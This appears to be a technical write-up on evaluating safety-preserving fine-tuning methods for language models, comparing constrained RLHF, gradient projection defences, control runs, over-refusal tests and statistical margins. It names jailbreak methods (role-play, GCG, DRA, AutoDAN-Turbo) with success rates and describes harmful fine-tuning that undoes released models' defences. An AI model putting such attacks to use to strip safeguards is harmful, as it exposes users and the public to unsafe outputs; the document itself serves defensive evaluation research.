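Training adjusts the multiplier λ according to how harmful the model is, regardless of whether the gradients conflict. In the running example, where g₁ is the gradient of the helpfulness loss and g₂ is the gradient of the cost, both objectives improve if λ is between 2.4 and 6.7. If the model is well within the harm limit, λ may be close to zero, in which case training will make the model more harmful. If the model stays over the limit for long enough, λ can rise above 6.7, and training will then make the model less helpful. MGDA would worsen neither objective, but unlike the constraint, it does not let the developer set a minimum level of safety.

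If training converges, the final model is a stationary point of a weighted sum with the final λ as its weight. A search over fixed weights could find the same trade-off, but the multiplier finds it in one run. The multiplier does not help with concave trade-offs, where training tends to swing back and forth across the limit. SPARD instead corrects the model after a step that breaks the limit, which avoids the multiplier but requires measuring a safety loss at every step.

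A limit on the average cost also permits occasional serious harm. If 90% of responses have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +9, the average is zero. The developer may need a limit below zero or a separate limit on the share of harmful responses. The cost model can also be wrong, and training will then favor harmful responses that it scores as safe.

Li and colleagues compared Safe RLHF, which uses a constraint, with MGDA and GAPO, which avoid gradient conflict. Safe RLHF scored lower than the other two on both objectives and left harmlessness almost unchanged (1.83, compared with 1.78 before training). The researchers suspect that Mistral-7B already nearly met the constraint, so the multiplier fell quickly and training put little weight on harmlessness. If so, Safe RLHF satisfied its constraint even though 32% of the responses still counted as harmful. But this does not explain why helpfulness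 reached only 5.02, compared with 9.52 when training on helpfulness alone. Unstable training or poor settings may also have lowered the score.

In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) consider Safe RLHF prone to excessive caution, whereas in Li and colleagues' experiments it added almost none. Liang and colleagues' method trains separate models for each preference and its opposite, subtracts their parameters to get a "preference vector", and adds the vectors to a base model with adjustable strength. On Llama-3.1-8B, Safe RLHF scored 5.44 for harmlessness and 1.58 for helpfulness, compared with 3.25 and 2.00 for preference vectors. On Mistral-7B, it scored −3.69 for helpfulness, the lowest of the five methods tested, while preference vectors scored 1.34. None of the five methods resolves gradient conflict.

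The two studies used different starting models and reward models, so their scores are not comparable, but together they suggest that the same limit can have very different effects in different setups. A fair test of Safe RLHF against RACO or GAPO would involve training Safe RLHF with several limits and the other methods with several weights, then comparing the helpfulness of equally harmless models.

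## Testing whether the method made the model safer

If a model fine-tuned with SafeGrad gives fewer unsafe responses than one given plain fine-tuning, the projection may not be the reason, because SafeGrad also trains on extra safety data with its own loss and weight. The model might also be safer only on prompts like those in the test, or it might refuse more requests of every kind. Control runs can show whether the projection caused the improvement, and a wider set of tests can show how far it extends.

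### The control runs

All runs should start from the same model and use the same customer data and test prompts.

| Control | What it rules out if the method still wins |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with the same safety loss and examples, over a range of weights | The safety data, its loss or a larger fixed weight explains the gain |
| Equal numbers of safety examples per step and equal total GPU time | The method won by training more on safety |
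| Equal search over learning rates for every method | The method won through better tuning |
| Three to five random seeds per setting | The method won by luck |
| Projection against a random direction that removes as much of the task gradient | Any equally large change to the task gradient would have helped |

If the gradient method takes more time per step than the baseline, researchers should use the same amount of extra time to try more loss weights for the baseline. Training the baseline for more steps instead could make it less safe.

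The random direction needs some care. In a large model, a direction drawn at random is almost perpendicular to the task gradient, so projecting against it would remove next to nothing. To remove the same amount as the real projection, the developer can draw a random unit vector n perpendicular to the task gradient g₁ and project against

r = cos × g₁ / |g₁| + √(1 − cos²) n,

where cos is the cosine between the task and safety gradients. With the lengths and cosine of the running example, both projections shorten the task gradient from 4 to 3.2. The real one brings its inner product with the safety gradient from −2.4 to zero, while the random one brings it only to about −1.5. Both runs should still add the safety gradient, as SafeGrad does. If they turn out equally safe, the safety direction was not what mattered.

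One ablation in OGPSA comes close to this control. When Sun and colleagues never refreshed the reference directions, projection did little to preserve Qwen's SimpleQA score, which suggests that the direction matters. However, the outdated directions may also have overlapped less with the safety gradient, so that projection removed less of it.

### An independent test of SafeGrad

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, compared SafeGrad with six other defences and a new method of their own. They fine-tuned on 1,000 examples for 20 epochs, with three seeds, and tested on 700 held-out harmful prompts. The harmful scores below are for Qwen-3.5-4B, which scored 35.0% before it was trained on film reviews mixed with harmful examples.

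| Method | 5% harmful | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 42.5 | 43.7 | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| SafeGrad | 37.7 | 39.3 | 41.5 | 44.5 |
| SafeLoRA | 35.1 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 31.1 | 32.5 | 33.9 | 34.0 |

SafeGrad reduced harm at every ratio of harmful data, but its harm score rose as the ratio increased, whereas in its original tests the score barely changed. SafeLoRA, which projects the trained adapter onto a safety-related subspace, had a nearly constant harm score.

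The size of these differences is uncertain. Entesari and Fazlyab mostly copied the other defences' settings from the original papers but tuned the settings of their own method. They also first trained each model on BeaverTails responses labelled as safe, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful score from 55.3% to 78.6%. A defence that keeps a model close to such a starting point can't make it very safe.

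### Safety loss and safe behaviour

A low safety loss on a few chosen refusals does not guarantee safe answers to other requests, and the average can hide failures even within the safety set. If the loss rises by 2 on five of 100 prompts and stays the same on the others, the average rises by only 0.1, yet the model may now answer those five. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the share of safety examples whose loss rises by more than a threshold τ. Their method changes the task gradient only when a step would threaten this limit. Since a count has no useful gradient, they replace it with the average of

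max( 1 + β (Δ − τ), 0 ),

where Δ is the rise in one example's loss. With their settings, τ = 0.1 and β = 10, this is simply max(10Δ, 0). In practice the method thus limits the average rise and ignores any falls. It focuses less on the worst cases than the paper suggests, but improvements on some prompts can no longer cancel out damage on others.

For testing, the developer can report the share of safety examples whose loss rose, then generate responses to new prompts and judge those.

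### Unseen harms and jailbreaks

To test the model on unseen kinds of harm, the developer should leave whole categories, such as fraud and malware, out of both the safety examples and the prompts used to choose settings. A method could protect better than the weighted sum on familiar categories but worse on new ones, as SPF's uneven protection across kinds of harm suggests. Entesari and Fazlyab's tests do not settle whether this happens, because they use BeaverTails throughout, as SafeGrad's original tests did.

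Jailbreaks can reveal differences that direct requests miss. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* reports these attack success rates for Mistral-7B after training on database queries:

| Attack | Original model | Plain fine-tuning | SPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% |
| Role-play | 42.6% | 56.4% | 7.6% |
| GCG, which searches for text that makes the model comply | 69.8% | 92.2% | 10.4% |
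| DRA, which disguises the request | 92.5% | 100% | 16.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, an agent that looks for new strategies | 96.9% | 100% | 33.6% |

SPF did better than the original model against every attack. But the strongest attack succeeded eight times as often as a direct request, so two methods that both score near zero on direct requests could have very different attack success rates under AutoDAN-Turbo. The developer should rerun each automated attack against every final model, because text that an attack found for one model may not work on another.

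### Longer fine-tuning

A defence can look stronger than it is if the test stops too early. With the Lisa defence, Llama's attack success rate was 12.0% after five epochs of training on harmful data, but 55.8% after twenty.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defences that a developer applies before releasing a model's weights. They attacked four models by training them on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful after the attack than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model scored 0.528.

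None of the six defences resolves gradient conflict, and each run used only one seed. SafeGrad and SPF correct the updates throughout training, and SPF's attack success rate reportedly fell in longer runs. Their protection ends when someone trains the model without the correction. *TamperBench* (2026) warns that researchers often evaluate safety only on the original aligned model, which can make safeguards look more resilient than they are. A developer who uses OGPSA for safety training should therefore fine-tune the resulting model on ordinary customer data and test it again.

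It helps to save checkpoints during training and measure ability as well as harm. In Zloczower and colleagues' tests, a defence called VAA kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but the defended model started with an ability score of 0.425, against 0.664 without the defence.

### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so every safety score needs a matching test on harmless requests. XSTest contains both dangerous requests and harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to kill a Python process. Sun and colleagues used only the dangerous half and counted partial refusals as refusals. After DPO, Qwen refused 94.5% of these requests when trained with OGPSA, compared with 87.0% with plain training. The OGPSA model also scored better at following instructions, which suggests that it did not refuse ordinary requests much more often,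 but only the harmless half could show whether it refused more of the harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses that half to measure how often a model wrongly refuses.

Counting refusals of harmless prompts can reverse a ranking based on attack success alone. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), safety training on jailbreak prompts alone left an 8-billion-parameter model refusing 74% to 84% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. Mixing in an equal number of such harmless prompts cut that rate to between 30% and 51%, but raised attack success from 2.1% to 5.1% in one version of the training and from 3.1% to 7.9% in another.

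### How many prompts and seeds

For a harmful score p measured on n prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 √( p (1 − p) / n ).

A score of 4.4% on 1,000 prompts has a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 points, so SafeGrad's scores of 3.9% and 4.4% at different harmful ratios are indistinguishable. Telling them apart reliably would take about 25,000 prompts per model. Testing both models on the same prompts helps somewhat, because the developer can then look only at the prompts on which they differ. If one model alone fails on 14 prompts and the other alone fails on nine, two equally safe models would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time.

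The formula doesn't work when there are no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 300 prompts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So the true failure rate could still be about 1% even if the model passes all 300 prompts. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

These margins don't account for mistakes by the classifier that judges the responses. If it wrongly flags 3% of safe responses, a perfectly safe model will score 3%. At a score of 4.4%, a person can read all 44 flagged responses out of 1,000 to check whether they are actually unsafe.

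The margins also cover only one trained model, and retraining with another seed can change the score by more than the choice of method does. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on harmless data with five seeds each. In the most extreme case, the same data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Scores also varied when they repeatedly tested the same model with random sampling. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of one configuration scored 72.0 and 81.0 on a measure of resilience. Several of the gaps between methods were no larger than that.

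*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives a clear case of a ranking that reversed. It compared two defences, RepNoise and BECON, after 20 epochs of harmful fine-tuning:

| Defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |

RepNoise does better on the first seed and BECON on the other two. Their averages differ by 6.8 points, but the standard error of that difference is 8.6 points, so three seeds are too few to tell which method is better on average. BECON is clearly more consistent across seeds, which may matter more to a provider that trains one model per customer.

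### Comparing trade-off curves

A single result per method often cannot settle which is better. These are Entesari and Fazlyab's results for Qwen-3.5-4B on mathematics problems, with half the data harmful:

| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Lisa | 53.2% | 29.0% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 36.0% | 26.7% |
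| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% |

SafeGrad beats Lisa on both measures. Entesari and Fazlyab's method is safer than SafeGrad but solves only half as many problems. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that accuracy should decide only among methods that keep harm at its starting level, which is reasonable for a provider that requires that level. But the table includes SafeGrad at only one setting. A larger safety weight might bring its harmful score down to 36%, and these results don't show what its accuracy would then be.

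For a better comparison, the developer can run each method at about five strengths, varying the safety weight ρ for SafeGrad and the weighted sum, and the number of protected directions for SPF. The developer then plots harm against task accuracy, discards any setting that another setting of the same method beats on both, and joins each method's remaining points into a curve. The useful figure is the difference in harm between methods at equal accuracy, measured at several acceptable levels of accuracy. If the curves cross, the better method depends on the accuracy the provider needs. The developer can estimate the uncertainty in the difference by redrawing both curves many times from random resamples of the prompts and seeds.

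The final curves should be measured on different prompts from those used to choose settings, because the best score among many runs is partly luck. If 21 runs all had a true harmful score of 4.4%, the lowest score measured on 1,000 prompts would be about 3.2% by chance. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) is a toolkit with shared datasets, defences and evaluation code, which makes it easier to run several methods under the same conditions.

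### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| The cosine is no longer negative, but the model behaves unsafely | The safety examples cover too few harms, or Adam's rescaling or curvature still raises the safety loss | Test unseen categories, and measure the safety loss before and after actual steps |
| Safety holds, but the task stalls | The projection removes too much, the safety weight is too high, or MGDA started at a minimum of the safety loss | Record how much of the task gradient remains, then protect fewer directions or lower the weight |
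| The gain vanishes against a weighted sum with a tuned weight | The method helped by giving safety more weight | Use the weighted sum |
| A random projection of equal size works as well | Changing or shrinking the task updates was enough | Try a lower learning rate or fewer steps |
| The model refuses direct requests but not jailbreaks | It learned a narrow way of refusing | Add more varied safety examples and rerun the attacks |
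| Attack success is low, but so is compliance with harmless requests | The model refuses too readily | Add harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones |
| The model is safe after five epochs but not after twenty | The method only delays the damage | Limit training, or compare methods at the longest run allowed |
| The ranking changes with the seed | There are too few runs or prompts | Add seeds and prompts before changing the method |
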